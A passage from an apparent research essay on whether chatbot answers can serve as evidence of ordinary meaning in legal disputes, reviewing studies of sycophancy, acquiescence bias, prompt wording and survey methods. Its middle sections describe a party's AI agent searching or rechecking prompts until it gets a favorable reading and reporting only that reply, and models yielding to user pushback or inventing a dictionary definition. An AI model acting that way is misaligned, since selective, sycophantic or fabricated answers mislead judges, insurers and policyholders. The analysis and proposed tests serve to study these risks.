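A lawyer can also ask openly for one side of the case. Waldon and colleagues asked Ministral for the strongest argument that "physically restrained" requires tangible force and then, in a new chat, for the strongest argument that it doesn't. Ministral produced both. The argument for tangible force included a made-up Merriam-Webster definition of "restrain". The opposing argument described a child told to stay in a bedroom as "physically restrained", which Waldon and colleagues doubt most speakers would accept.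 They recommend such requests for brainstorming. The risk is low when the reader can see the prompt, but a brief that quoted only the reply would be misleading.

### Stating a preference, a role or a client

A user might instead ask an ordinary question and mention which answer they would welcome. Parikh compared "Is Luna the better choice?" with "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Adding the statement raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Some of the models had been released only weeks before the paper.

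We can't simply apply this figure to legal disputes. If someone has settled on a name for their cat, that is some evidence that the name suits them, so a reasonable adviser might also agree more often. But an insurer's preference is not evidence of what "landscaping" means.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, included a task closer to legal interpretation. Six models read posts in which people described a personal conflict, then judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a nudge towards one answer or the other, ranging from "I think maybe" to expressions of certainty. The researchers measured the effect as

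S = log₁₀(P₊ / P₋),

where P₊ is how often the model gave an answer when nudged towards it, and P₋ is how often it gave the same answer when nudged away from it. A score of 0 means that the nudge had no effect, and 0.3 means that the answer was about twice as common with the favourable nudge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as common. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about 3.3 times. Telling a model not to be swayed by the user was an unreliable remedy, and in some models it made the effect worse.

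The nudges contained no new facts, so a careful reader should have ignored them. Nudges phrased as questions generally had less effect than flat statements and commands.

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* challenged models' answers to legal questions over several turns and found that they abandoned an initially correct answer in 62.1% of cases. The model that best resisted users who claimed to be attorneys still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. Disagreement itself may therefore influence models more than a user's claim to be a lawyer.

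*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed the same answers with and without a line of pushback in eleven leading models, a control that Lee and Egbert's conversation lacked. The effect of pushback was several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided. That matters for courts, because people seldom litigate over words whose application is obvious. But in the models that pushback affected most, questions they had answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect.

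A client's story can also shape the answer. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients whose accounts came from real court cases, then write a legal memo. Models often accepted the client's version and used it to write analysis in the client's favour. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning, partly because it failed to correct many of the client's claims. The study never reversed the clients' roles, so we can't tell whether the models favoured whoever was asking or believed the only account they had heard. To separate the two, a researcher could give a model the same policy and the same facts about Snell's trampoline, and change only whether the user represents Snell or the insurer.

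Assigning the model a role can bias later prompts in a subtler way. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) argues that a model asked to summarise a case as, say, a defence attorney may select the facts that suit that role. If someone then pastes the summary into a neutrally worded question, the prompt still reflects that selection. In Snell's case, one summary might mention the retaining walls and another only the trampoline.

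### Leading questions put to people and to models

Leading questions sway people too. Survey researchers have long known about *acquiescence bias*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and one common estimate of the effect is around 10%. If the same wordings swayed models about as much as they sway people, a judge could rely on the rules that survey designers already follow.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja and colleagues compared nine models with people, using 2,578 pairs of questions. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally didn't show the human patterns of bias. Training on human ratings made them less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

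In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) repeated part of this work on legal texts, with questions such as whether a contract clause is valid. The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with the statement in 3,394 English questions. When the question was "Do you disagree?", answering "no" counted as agreement.

| Model | Choice of two named options | Plain yes/no | "Do you agree?" | "Don't you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
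|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 43% |

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. His counts don't support this where "no" expresses agreement. When GPT-4o had two named options, it sided with the statement 2,129 times, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" 2,129 times. GPT-4o did so 1,476 times, fewer than consistency requires. Braun compares the 1,476 with the 1,265 times that GPT-4o had picked the other option. By that comparison, even a consistent model would seem to lean towards "no", because 2,129 is also more than 1,265.

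The middle three columns look much more like human acquiescence. In every model, agreement rose from the plain question to "Do you agree?" and again to "Don't you agree?", a wording that suggests the asker expects a "yes". The total increase was between 5 and 16 percentage points, although the smallest single step, one point for Llama-3.3-70B, could be chance. Braun notes that "Don't you agree?" is somewhat ambiguous. On the German questions, however, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 37% to 27% over the same three wordings.

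Newer models are harder to predict from human behaviour. Parikh found that ending a question with "right?" made older models slightly more likely to agree but made many recent ones less likely to. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question, but 14 points more often when the question ended with "maybe?" This seems to conflict with Bhalla and Gligorić, who found that certainty generally strengthened a nudge. Grammar may explain the difference, since "right?" turns the user's view into a question, and the models that agreed less often after "right?" still agreed with the plain statement "I've settled on Luna".

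In recent models, ending a question with "maybe?" or mentioning a client's position earlier in the chat is more likely to produce a "yes" than ending the question with "right?". A lawyer knows to object when an opponent ends a question with "right?" but might well overlook the other two.

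## Whether a party's agent could search for a favorable reading

Waldon and colleagues reversed the trampoline verdict with one sentence they wrote by hand. An agent could look for such sentences much faster. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task for someone (its principal) and chooses the steps itself. Suppose Snell's insurer gives an agent the policy and the facts and asks for evidence that installing a trampoline isn't landscaping. The agent could put the question to several chatbots in hundreds of wordings and attach the most helpful reply to a letter.

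The argument that such a search is a real danger rests on four premises: neutral-looking wordings of the same question produce different verdicts, the party's own agent chooses among the wordings, nobody else sees the runs it discards, and someone (a judge, a counterparty or the agent itself) gives weight to the reply it keeps. Each premise is open to objection, and the seriousness of the objections depends partly on how many tries a search takes.

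### How many tries it takes

The insurance experiment by Purushothama and colleagues gives the best figures on the effect of wording. GPT-4 judged 138 scenarios in nine wordings each, and 220 of its 1,242 verdicts differed from the verdict that most wordings gave for the same scenario. A lawyer who uses one wording chosen at random therefore has an 18% chance of getting the rarer verdict. But in 133 of the 138 scenarios (96%), each verdict came from at least one wording, so a lawyer who tries all nine can nearly always report whichever verdict the client needs.

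| Different wordings tried, picked at random | Chance of at least one minority verdict from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 96% |

These odds overstate what a lawyer could use, because several of the wordings are too contorted to show a judge, such as "Do you disagree that Steve is not covered?" Without the four worst wordings, the 15 models were unanimous in 33% of cases. A lawyer could still find a favorable answer in the other two-thirds, but this figure mixes GPT-4 with much weaker models.

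For GPT-4 alone, the published counts don't show which wordings produced the 220 minority verdicts. No scenario had more than four, so the four worst wordings could account for all of them, and the other five might have given the same verdict as one another in every scenario. Those five could also have given conflicting verdicts in all 133 scenarios. The actual number is probably somewhere between, since the double negative shifted GPT-4's probabilities more than any other wording did. The 96% is therefore an upper limit for these nine wordings, though a real user could write others.

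An agent can also repeat a single wording until it gets lucky. In Lee and Egbert's test, 18 of ChatGPT's 100 replies amounted to saying that the work was not landscaping "in the traditional sense". (That this is also 18% is a coincidence.) If every new chat has an independent 18% chance of such a reply, the chance of getting at least one in ten chats is

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

With only a hundred runs, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%, which would put the chance of at least one success in ten chats between about 72% and 96%. The insurer's agent would find only a hedged reply, but could quote it in a letter.

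All these figures come from older models: GPT-4 and a version of ChatGPT that Lee and Egbert don't identify. They show how quickly selection can turn a rare answer into a likely one, but we can't use them to estimate the odds with a chatbot released in 2026.

### Verdicts that rarely change

Arbel and Hoffman think that an agent searching for a favorable reading would often find little. They recalculated Choi's results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, counting how many of the 2,000 rephrasings of each dispute reversed the model's verdict. The share was at most 1.8% and 3.0%, respectively, in two of the five disputes, and between 2% and 9% in a third. It approached a coin toss only in the remaining two (28–52% and 31–47%). They add that all five disputes were among the most contested questions that appeals courts see, and that Choi did not let the models reason before answering. They have not published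 the calculation, but if it is right, the model's verdicts should be even more stable in many ordinary disputes.

Even if rephrasing a question rarely reverses the model's verdict, an agent could find a reversal by trying many rephrasings. If 1.8% of rephrasings reverse the verdict, a judge who tries three has about a 5% chance of encountering a reversal by accident. An agent that tries a hundred has about an 84% chance, and in the full set of 2,000 it would find 36 and could keep the one that reads most naturally. Engineers already use programs that propose prompts, score the results and build on the best ones, normally to make a model more accurate. If such a program scored prompts by how well the results matched the client's preferred verdict, it would steer towards reversals rather than try rephrasings at random.

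Some of those 36 might be unusable, however. Choi had Claude 3.5 rewrite the whole scenario, including the disputed term, and Purushothama and colleagues note that the rewrites sometimes changed the wording substantially. If most of the reversals came from rewrites that changed the question, the other side could fairly reject them, and a search limited to rewrites that kept the question the same might find nothing. Someone would have to read the rewrites that produced reversals to find out.

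Arbel and Hoffman expect models to discourage litigation, because parties who can foresee the result have less reason to fight. If they are right, disputes in which a model's verdict hardly ever changes will tend to settle, and a larger share of those that reach a judge will be ones in which the verdict changes easily. A low average rate of reversal across all disputes would then understate the rate in the cases judges decide.

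An agent searching for a favorable reading may find fewer with reasoning models, since GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording. But *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, some of them reasoning models, on arguments about constitutional law, and found that logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced their judgments. The models labelled fewer than 70% of the items correctly, and some mid-sized models without reasoning beat the open reasoning models. Judging a constitutional argument is a different task from deciding whether a word covers a trampoline, so these findings don't contradict the GPT-5 result, but they suggest that robustness in one legal task may not carry over to another.

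Many reasoning models also let the user set how much effort they spend, so an agent could run the landscaping question at low, medium and high effort and, if the verdicts differed, report only the one that favored its party.

If each model becomes consistent but the models disagree with one another, a party can shop for a favorable model instead of a favorable prompt. The result would be more convincing, because the insurer could truthfully say that its chosen model always gave the same answer. But there might not be much disagreement to exploit. In their own experiments with missing contract terms, Arbel and Hoffman found that current models tend to make the same mistakes.

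### When both sides search

Snell's lawyer can also search for a favorable reading. Arbel and Hoffman propose that a lawyer who relies on a model disclose the prompt, the model and its settings, and that the opponent run a competing query. The judge can then consider whether either prompt was loaded. They call this arrangement "self-enforcing" because both sides have the contract and can test it themselves, and they doubt that the parties would often fight full battles with competing models. Their proposal concerns terms missing from a contract, but it would work just as well for the meaning of "landscaping". A query also costs far less than a survey, so an ordinary policyholder could afford to answer the insurer's evidence.

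A competing query would stop the insurer from winning on one odd reply, but it might not show the judge what the model usually answers. In 63 of the 138 insurance scenarios, GPT-4 gave one verdict for eight wordings and the opposite verdict for the ninth. If each side searched and filed its best reply, the judge would see a tie even though the verdicts split eight to one. The side with eight favorable verdicts could correct this only by reporting all nine. If it reported only some, the judge could not tell which side's wording was the exception.

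The objection also assumes an opponent who knows to try a different chatbot or reword the question. A policyholder without a lawyer may not think to do either, and a judge who queries a chatbot in chambers has no opponent.

### What a rerun can expose

An opponent who has the prompt can easily expose a rare reply that an agent chose to keep by running the prompt again, as long as the opponent can still use the same version of the model with the same settings. Suppose the insurer's agent asked a fair question many times and kept a reply that comes up only 18% of the time. If Snell's lawyer ran the same prompt five times, the chance that all five replies would match the insurer's is about 0.02%.

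A lucky wording is much harder to catch. At a low temperature the model may give the same verdict every time it is asked that question, so rerunning it makes the insurer's evidence look stronger. Snell's lawyer would have to try other wordings. Even if those led to the opposite verdict, they would show that the wording mattered, not that the agent had searched for a favorable one, and the insurer could reply that it had asked the obvious question once.

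A double negative in the prompt would surely arouse suspicion, which is one reason to discount the 96%. But a curious person might type "If not, what would you call it?", and an agent that has found several wordings that work can drop the strange ones.

Arbel and Hoffman want severe and visible penalties for fabricated outputs, a term they use broadly to include underhanded ways of steering a model. They compare such steering to bribing an expert. The comparison fits a lawyer who hides instructions in a prompt better than one who asks ten fair questions and files one of the replies. In the second case, the question was reasonable and the reply is genuine, and the judge is misled only because the other nine replies were left out.

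### Who relies on the reply

The insurer's agent might write its reply to persuade a judge. So far the reward for this is small, because the chatbot's answer decided none of the three published cases in which judges consulted one. The reward would grow if courts accepted Arbel and Hoffman's proposal to treat a model's output as ordinary evidence that the parties can contest. But the agent would also be more likely to be caught, because a trained opponent would have the prompt and a reason to attack it.

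A counterparty in a dispute outside court is easier to impress than a court. An insurer could reject a claim in a letter that quotes a chatbot's confident explanation of why a trampoline isn't landscaping. The policyholder, who may never see the prompt, has to decide whether the dispute is worth a lawyer's fee, and if they give up, nobody examines the chatbot's answer.

The situation is different when an agent decides for itself whether a rule applies to its principal. Snell's case suggests an example, because he lost his cover over a question on the application form, not over "landscaping". Suppose an agent fills in such a form for another landscaper and has to decide whether a ground-level trampoline counts as "playground equipment". If a "yes" would raise the premium or end the application, a "no" helps the agent finish its task. The agent writes the query, reads the reply and acts on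 it, and the insurer sees only a ticked box. The agent benefits immediately, and the insurer is unlikely to notice until someone gets hurt. The landscaper may then lose his cover because of the convenient reading, so a principal has good reason to want an agent that is accurate as well as helpful.

A party's agent can select a reading without anyone intending it to. Suppose it accepts a "no" at once but rechecks every "yes", up to three attempts in all, because a "yes" causes trouble. To an engineer, this might look like ordinary error handling. If the model answers "no" 18% of the time, the agent will end up with "no" in 45% of cases (1 − 0.82³). If it instead accepted "no" only after getting it three times in a row, it would end up with "no" in 0.6% of cases (0.18³), even though the model and the question are the same and each query is fair.

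People do something similar when they stop at the first reply that matches their hunch. An agent may at least create a record of its attempts, unlike a judge who relies on memory. But the record helps only if someone saves it and has a reason to read it.

Both sides might instead accept a model as arbiter. Arbel and Hoffman expect sophisticated parties to write "Choice of Model" clauses into their contracts, naming the model and the protocol that will govern disputes over missing or ambiguous terms. Neither side could then pick a model after a dispute arises. If the protocol also fixes the question, prompt shopping largely disappears, but the parties can still argue over how to describe the facts. Describing the work as installing a trampoline rather than building a retaining wall could change the answer. That argument would matter a great deal because the parties have agreed to give the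 model's reply great weight.

The clause also lets the search happen before the contract is signed. Arbel and Hoffman point out that it is rational to run a contract through the chosen model before signing it, and they imagine both sides doing this. If neither objects to the model's prediction, both may have accepted it, or one may have disliked it and kept quiet to save the deal. With a standard insurance policy, the insurer is much more likely than the customer to run the test. It could try a hundred definitions of "landscaping" and print the one under which the model rejects the most claims, and the customer would never see the others.

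Evidence about the drafting could reveal such a search, and Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts let parties ask which models the drafters used and what those models predicted. They acknowledge that the parol evidence rule, which restricts the use of earlier negotiations to interpret a written contract, is an obstacle. They would also read a clause that names a model but no version as including later versions. This makes the insurer's advance testing less valuable, because a later version may answer differently, as OpenAI's replacement model did on the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement. A frozen version is more predictable for both sides, but it lets whoever writes the contract test the wording on the same model that will later interpret it.

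*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found an apparent lean towards corporations in judgments of reasonableness. If that lean extended to insurance terms, an insurer might not need to search for a favorable reading, because it could propose the model as a neutral arbiter. Repeating the question would not reveal the lean, since the model would give much the same answer each time.

### LLM hacking

The closest measurement of such a search comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. A model might, for example, label each sentence of a political party's manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes the test result. They call it *LLM hacking* when that choice leads to a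 wrong conclusion, whether deliberately or by accident. The name comes from *p-hacking*, in which researchers vary their analysis until a result is statistically significant.

Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They collected 13 million labels and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion drawn from a model's labels with the one drawn from human labels. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. They set the temperature to zero, so the differences come mainly from the choice of model and prompt, not from random variation between runs.

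They then measured how often at least one combination of model and prompt led to each kind of wrong conclusion. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, some combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the 94.4% to 69.7% and the 98.1% to 68.1%. Some combination also gave the right conclusion almost every time, so an honest researcher and a dishonest one could report opposite findings using equally respectable methods. Baumann and colleagues write that it is virtually impossible to tell the two apart afterwards.

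The figures for the seven best models also show that a search has limits. A single combination, picked at random, produced a false difference about 27% of the time. A search through at least 35 combinations would succeed almost every time if each were an independent draw. It actually succeeded 69.7% of the time, about what four independent draws would give. Good models with sensible prompts tend to go wrong on the same hypotheses, so after several failures, each further attempt is less likely to succeed. This overlap does not affect the 86% for ten reruns of the landscaping question, because new chats with the same model, unlike different wordings or models, are independent as long as nothing carries over between them.

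The researchers found that wrong conclusions were common even without a deliberate search. The average risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, much like a borderline case in law. Surprisingly, the risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed on a task, so a search for a favorable reading may succeed even where ordinary speakers would agree.

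The 94.4% is not an insurer's chance of reversing the trampoline verdict. A statistical test combines hundreds or thousands of labels, so a slight bias in the labelling can push the result across the threshold even if most labels are right, whereas the trampoline question calls for a single verdict. The models also had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and the newest of them date from 2025. The advantage of searching over choosing once is more likely to carry over to the insurance case. Among the seven best models, searching raised the chance of a false difference from 27% to 70%. With GPT-4 in the insurance scenarios, it raised the chance of a minority verdict from 18% to 96%.

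### Whether agents would search unasked

The calculations show what a search could find, but not whether agents would search on their own. No published experiment appears to have given an agent a client, a disputed everyday word and a free choice of prompts, and then recorded which reading it adopted. The nearest evidence concerns lawyers' tasks, namely the client interviews that Zhang, Shi and colleagues simulated and the role-based case summaries in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*. Neither study tested whether a model would repeat a query after an unfavorable answer about a word's meaning.

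In a simple test, researchers could give an agent the same application form and the same trampoline each time, change only whether "yes" or "no" lowers the client's premium, and record every query. If the agent rechecked verdicts that hurt the client more often than verdicts that helped, it would be selecting its reading, even if each question it asked was unobjectionable.

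## Surveys of ordinary readers as a check

If an insurer files a chatbot's reply that installing a trampoline isn't landscaping, the most direct check is to ask ordinary speakers whether it is. Their answers don't depend on what the insurer's agent typed, so this check works even when nobody knows how the agent arrived at that wording. Researchers also use surveys to test whether a model asked in a certain way tends to answer as people do.

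### A survey about vehicles

One early comparison took its human answers from *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020), a study of dictionaries and corpora, not language models. Tobia gave some people only the word "vehicle" and asked whether various things, such as a bicycle or a canoe, are vehicles. Others judged the same things without seeing the word. They read either a dictionary definition or a sample of uses from a corpus, with "vehicle" replaced by a made-up word such as "ailac", so they had to rely on what they read and not on their own knowledge of "vehicle".

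The dictionary definition and the corpus data both often led people away from ordinary usage. The definition was so broad that it included roller skates. The corpus data, full of words like "motor" and "electric", was so narrow that only half of the people who used it counted a bus as a vehicle. Verdicts based on these tools diverged from ordinary judgments 20–35% of the time on average, and 80–100% of the time for the hardest examples. Arbel and Hoffman claim that language models are "good enough" compared with dictionaries, so these figures help their case. But the figures probably overstate how badly dictionaries mislead courts, because a judge who looks up "vehicle" already knows the word and can notice when a definition is wrong.

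Tobia also emailed about 700 American judges, and 96 completed the survey. Their answers closely resembled those of law students and of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All three groups split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle.

His largest experiment had 2,835 participants, but he divided them among ten terms and four methods, so each combination had only about 71. Later writers sometimes cite the full number as if everyone had answered the question about vehicles. The percentages in the next comparison are all multiples of 1/73, so 73 people must have answered. With a group that small, an object that divides the public evenly could easily score between 39% and 61%.

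### Four ways to ask a model about a canoe

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, used four prompts to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo about 25 objects from Tobia's survey. They ran each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, where replies occur in proportion to the model's probabilities. They avoided the more accurate GPT-4 because they feared it would hide a reading that nearly half of people might share. In the table, a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between the model and people.

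| Prompt | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a vehicle, yes or no? | Always "yes" for 11 objects, always "no" for three | 0.005 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Always "yes" for 12 objects | 0.002 |
| What percentage of survey participants said "yes"? | Averages near the middle for almost every object | 0.002 |
| How many said "yes"? Choose one of seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all" | Close to people on likely vehicles, too high on some unlikely ones | 0.28 |

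The plain question failed partly because GPT-3.5's answers did not reflect how much people disagreed. The model called a bicycle a vehicle every time, as most people did, but a third of people said it was not one. The model also misjudged the majority view of some objects. More than 85% of its replies called a drone a vehicle, compared with 19% of people. Asking for a definition first made its answers even more one-sided.

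The last two prompts ask what people believe, which is what a survey measures. When the model had to give a percentage, its answers for a single object ranged from 0 to 100, so the averages were near 50. Engel and McAdams attribute this to language models' weakness with numbers and suggest that phrases like "very few" suit a system trained on text. Their explanation is plausible, and the phrases did produce a much better fit, although the model still rated toy cars, drones and roller skates too highly.

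The p-value of 0.28 is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the 25 model figures as a group with the 25 human figures and ignores which object each figure belongs to. A model that scored trucks at 5% and crutches at 97% could pass. The published chart shows that GPT-3.5 made no such mistake. With only 25 objects, the test can also miss real differences, and Engel and McAdams acknowledge that passing it does not prove a match.

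A more serious risk lies in how Engel and McAdams chose the prompt. They tried four, kept the one that fitted, and then judged its quality on the same 25 objects. An agent that shops for a verdict does much the same thing with a different goal. The chosen prompt may fit because it captures what people believe or because it happens to suit these objects, and only tests on new words can show which. Tobia's largest experiment could supply those words, since it covered nine other terms, including "weapon", "clothing" and "furniture", with 25 objects each. Engel and McAdams themselves call for more testing, and say that courts should not consider such evidence unless someone has checked the prompting method against a reliable benchmark.

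They then used the winning prompt to ask questions that no survey had covered. For example, they told the model which rule the word "vehicle" appeared in. The model rated a bicycle at 82% under a rule that raises the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle, and at 70% under a rule against driving while drunk. People might shift in the same way, but Tobia's participants judged the word without any rule, so we can't confirm this from their answers.

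### Where the insurance answers came from

A similar prompt did much worse on the insurance scenarios that Purushothama and colleagues later used to test 15 models. The scenarios come from *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), which has 46 stories about policyholders, each in three versions. In one story, Tom's home insurance covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the version meant to be clearly covered, a strong wind damages his roof. In the one meant to be clearly not covered, Tom is working on the roof in the wind when his phone startles him, and he drops a toolbox through the roof. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house.

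The researchers recruited 1,380 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and paid each 85 cents for about three minutes' work. Each person read three stories, one of each kind. The researchers excluded 34 people who got both clear cases wrong and eight who were not native English speakers.

People agreed less about the clear cases than the researchers had expected. When the claim was meant to be covered, 89% of answers were "yes", but when it was meant not to be covered, only 72% were "no". Some people may have sympathised with the policyholder, or the researchers may have misjudged how obvious the cases were. If sympathy was the reason, a model that rejected such a claim might have read the words correctly and still not matched people's answers.

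Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues then asked text-davinci-003, the 2022 OpenAI model that had also been given the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement, to predict the survey answers. The model completed a sentence stating how many of 100 English speakers would believe the claim was covered, using words such as "sixty". It answered "ninety" 64% of the time and "eighty" 34% of the time. These predictions accounted for only 19% of the variation in the human answers. When the prompt included nine scenarios with their survey results, the figure rose to 33%.

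Even with those examples, the model could be badly wrong. In one scenario, a storm cuts the power, and Cam takes a candle to the attic, drops it and burns most of the roof. Only 3% of people thought that his insurance for storm damage applied, but the model's most common prediction was "ninety". Predictions like this exaggerated how much people agreed in scenarios that divided them, but here the model also got the majority's verdict wrong.

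Like the successful prompt about vehicles, this one asked what other people believe and took the answer in words. The model and materials differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a lawyer can't assume that asking about other people's beliefs will work for a new dispute just because it worked for "vehicle".

### One figure, two conclusions

GPT-4 matched the human majority 83% of the time on the insurance scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues consider that too low, but Martínez considers a nearly identical rate at least as good as the courts' own. Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude from other evidence that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers.

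Tobia's data help explain why reasonable people draw opposite conclusions. On a randomly chosen object from the 25, a randomly chosen respondent from the 73 had about an 80% chance of siding with the majority. GPT-4 was tested on different items, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that consulting GPT-4 is about as informative as asking one ordinary person. Judges answered much as laypeople did, so a judge's first reaction is probably about as informative too.

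That may be good enough for a judge who has only intuition to rely on, but a survey of 100 people does much better. About two-thirds of people call a bicycle a vehicle, and a random sample of 100 would almost always show the same majority.

An average score also combines easy items with the hard ones that litigants mostly fight over. And a model repeats its mistakes, so if every insurer's agent consults the same model, its misreading of "storm damage" affects every policyholder with that clause. When judges rely on intuition instead, one may misread the phrase and the next may read it correctly.

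### Why intuition is a poor check

A judge who receives a chatbot's answer about a word's meaning will compare it with his own sense of the word. He might also ask whether most people would agree, but people are bad at judging this because of false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views.

Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, who asked laypeople and American judges about insurance claims that depended on the meaning of "pollution" or "earth movement". The participants split roughly evenly, but each side tended to think it was the majority. The 2023 study repeated the experiment on a larger scale. After giving a verdict, participants estimated how many of 100 others would agree with it. In the controversial scenarios, they overestimated agreement by an average of 15 percentage points.

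The estimates also barely tracked actual agreement, rising by only about two points when it rose by ten. So a person's feeling that everyone reads a clause the same way is weak evidence that they do.

Engel and McAdams report an example from the Supreme Court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought common sense showed that the instruction did not allow this, but 92% of respondents in a later survey said that the babysitter had not violated it. Barrett could reply that the trip still went beyond what the parent expected. That is a slightly different question from whether the babysitter violated the instruction, but a survey can at least measure the two separately.

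An agent that checks its own reading faces a similar problem. If it decides that a ground-level trampoline isn't "playground equipment" and then asks its model whether most people would agree, the same model produces both the verdict and the reassurance. The evidence comes from older models, but text-davinci-003 predicted large majorities in almost every case, and GPT-4's probabilities were more extreme than the actual split in public opinion.

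### Building a survey about landscaping

A researcher designing a survey for Snell's case would start by choosing the *population*, and has to do so before seeing any answers. American adults would be a natural choice because ordinary meaning concerns speakers in general, but the insurer might argue for people who buy business insurance.

The *vignette*, the short story that respondents read, should describe the whole job, including the drain and the retaining walls, and quote the policy's words. It should leave out the injured girl, because sympathy for her might influence the answers. The question could be "Is this work landscaping?" The possible answers could be "yes", "no" and "can't decide", in an order that varies between respondents.

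*Control questions* show whether respondents are paying attention and whether the wording biases their answers. In a survey about the meaning of "landscaping", some respondents would read about a contractor who plants shrubs and lays a lawn, and others about one who rewires a kitchen. If a third of the second group said that rewiring a kitchen is landscaping, there would be reason to doubt the survey. Even very simple questions need controls, since five of Tobia's 73 respondents said that a vehicle is not a vehicle.

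The same method would help with chatbots. If a model answers "no" when asked whether the trampoline is landscaping, a researcher can use the same wording to ask about planting shrubs. A second "no" would show that the wording, or the model, produces "no" regardless of the work.

In a *pretest*, a few people answer the draft and explain in their own words what they think it means. Their explanations would show, for instance, if some of them were judging whether Snell had done the job safely.

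Then there is *sample size*. Chief Justice Roberts suggested a poll of 100. Suppose 60 say "yes" and 40 say "no", with nobody undecided. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096,

or just under ten percentage points. The true share of "yes" could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the poll barely shows a majority. If the public were evenly divided, a split of 60 to 40 or wider, in either direction, would still happen about 6% of the time. With 400 respondents the margin falls to about five points. With 30, roughly the number behind each insurance scenario, it grows to almost 18. The formula assumes a random sample, which volunteers on a website are not, and it says nothing about errors caused by the question.

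Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Paying 100 respondents 85 cents each costs $85, and participant payments for the whole study of 138 scenarios came to under $1,200. Platform fees, an expert's time and arguing over the results would add far more. A policyholder who has just received a rejection letter is unlikely to commission a survey, and an agent filling in forms can't wait for one. But researchers can survey recurring questions in advance, before any party has a stake in the answer. For example, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse recruited 4,500 people to test whether ordinary readers follow the canons that judges use to interpret statutes in many different cases.

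### Surveys can mislead too

A party can also commission several surveys and report only the most favorable one, but this is much less likely to work than rerunning a chatbot. Suppose an insurer wants at least 60% of respondents to say "no", and the public is split 50–50. A fair survey of 100 people will produce that result about 3% of the time, and five separate surveys will produce it at least once about 13% of the time. If 60% of the public would say "yes", the chance that a single survey shows at least 60% saying "no" is less than one in 10,000. Rerunning a chatbot is more effective because each run gives one answer instead of averaging many, and it costs almost nothing.

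Question wording is easier to abuse. The follow-up "If not, what would you call it?" might influence people as it influenced Ministral. An earlier question about playgrounds could make respondents think of the trampoline as play equipment, and respondents who guess that an insurer is paying may try to please or punish it. Survey researchers can reduce these effects by randomising the order of questions, hiding the sponsor and giving different wordings to different groups. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues also publicly registered their methods, exclusions and analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to change the plan after seeing the results.

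Solan and his colleagues tested whether sympathy for the policyholder affected how respondents read an insurance policy. For some respondents, the policy paid if the event counted as pollution or earth movement, while for others that same classification meant it did not pay. Respondents who only wanted the policyholder to win would have read the terms more broadly in the first version than in the second. The researchers found no sign that they did.

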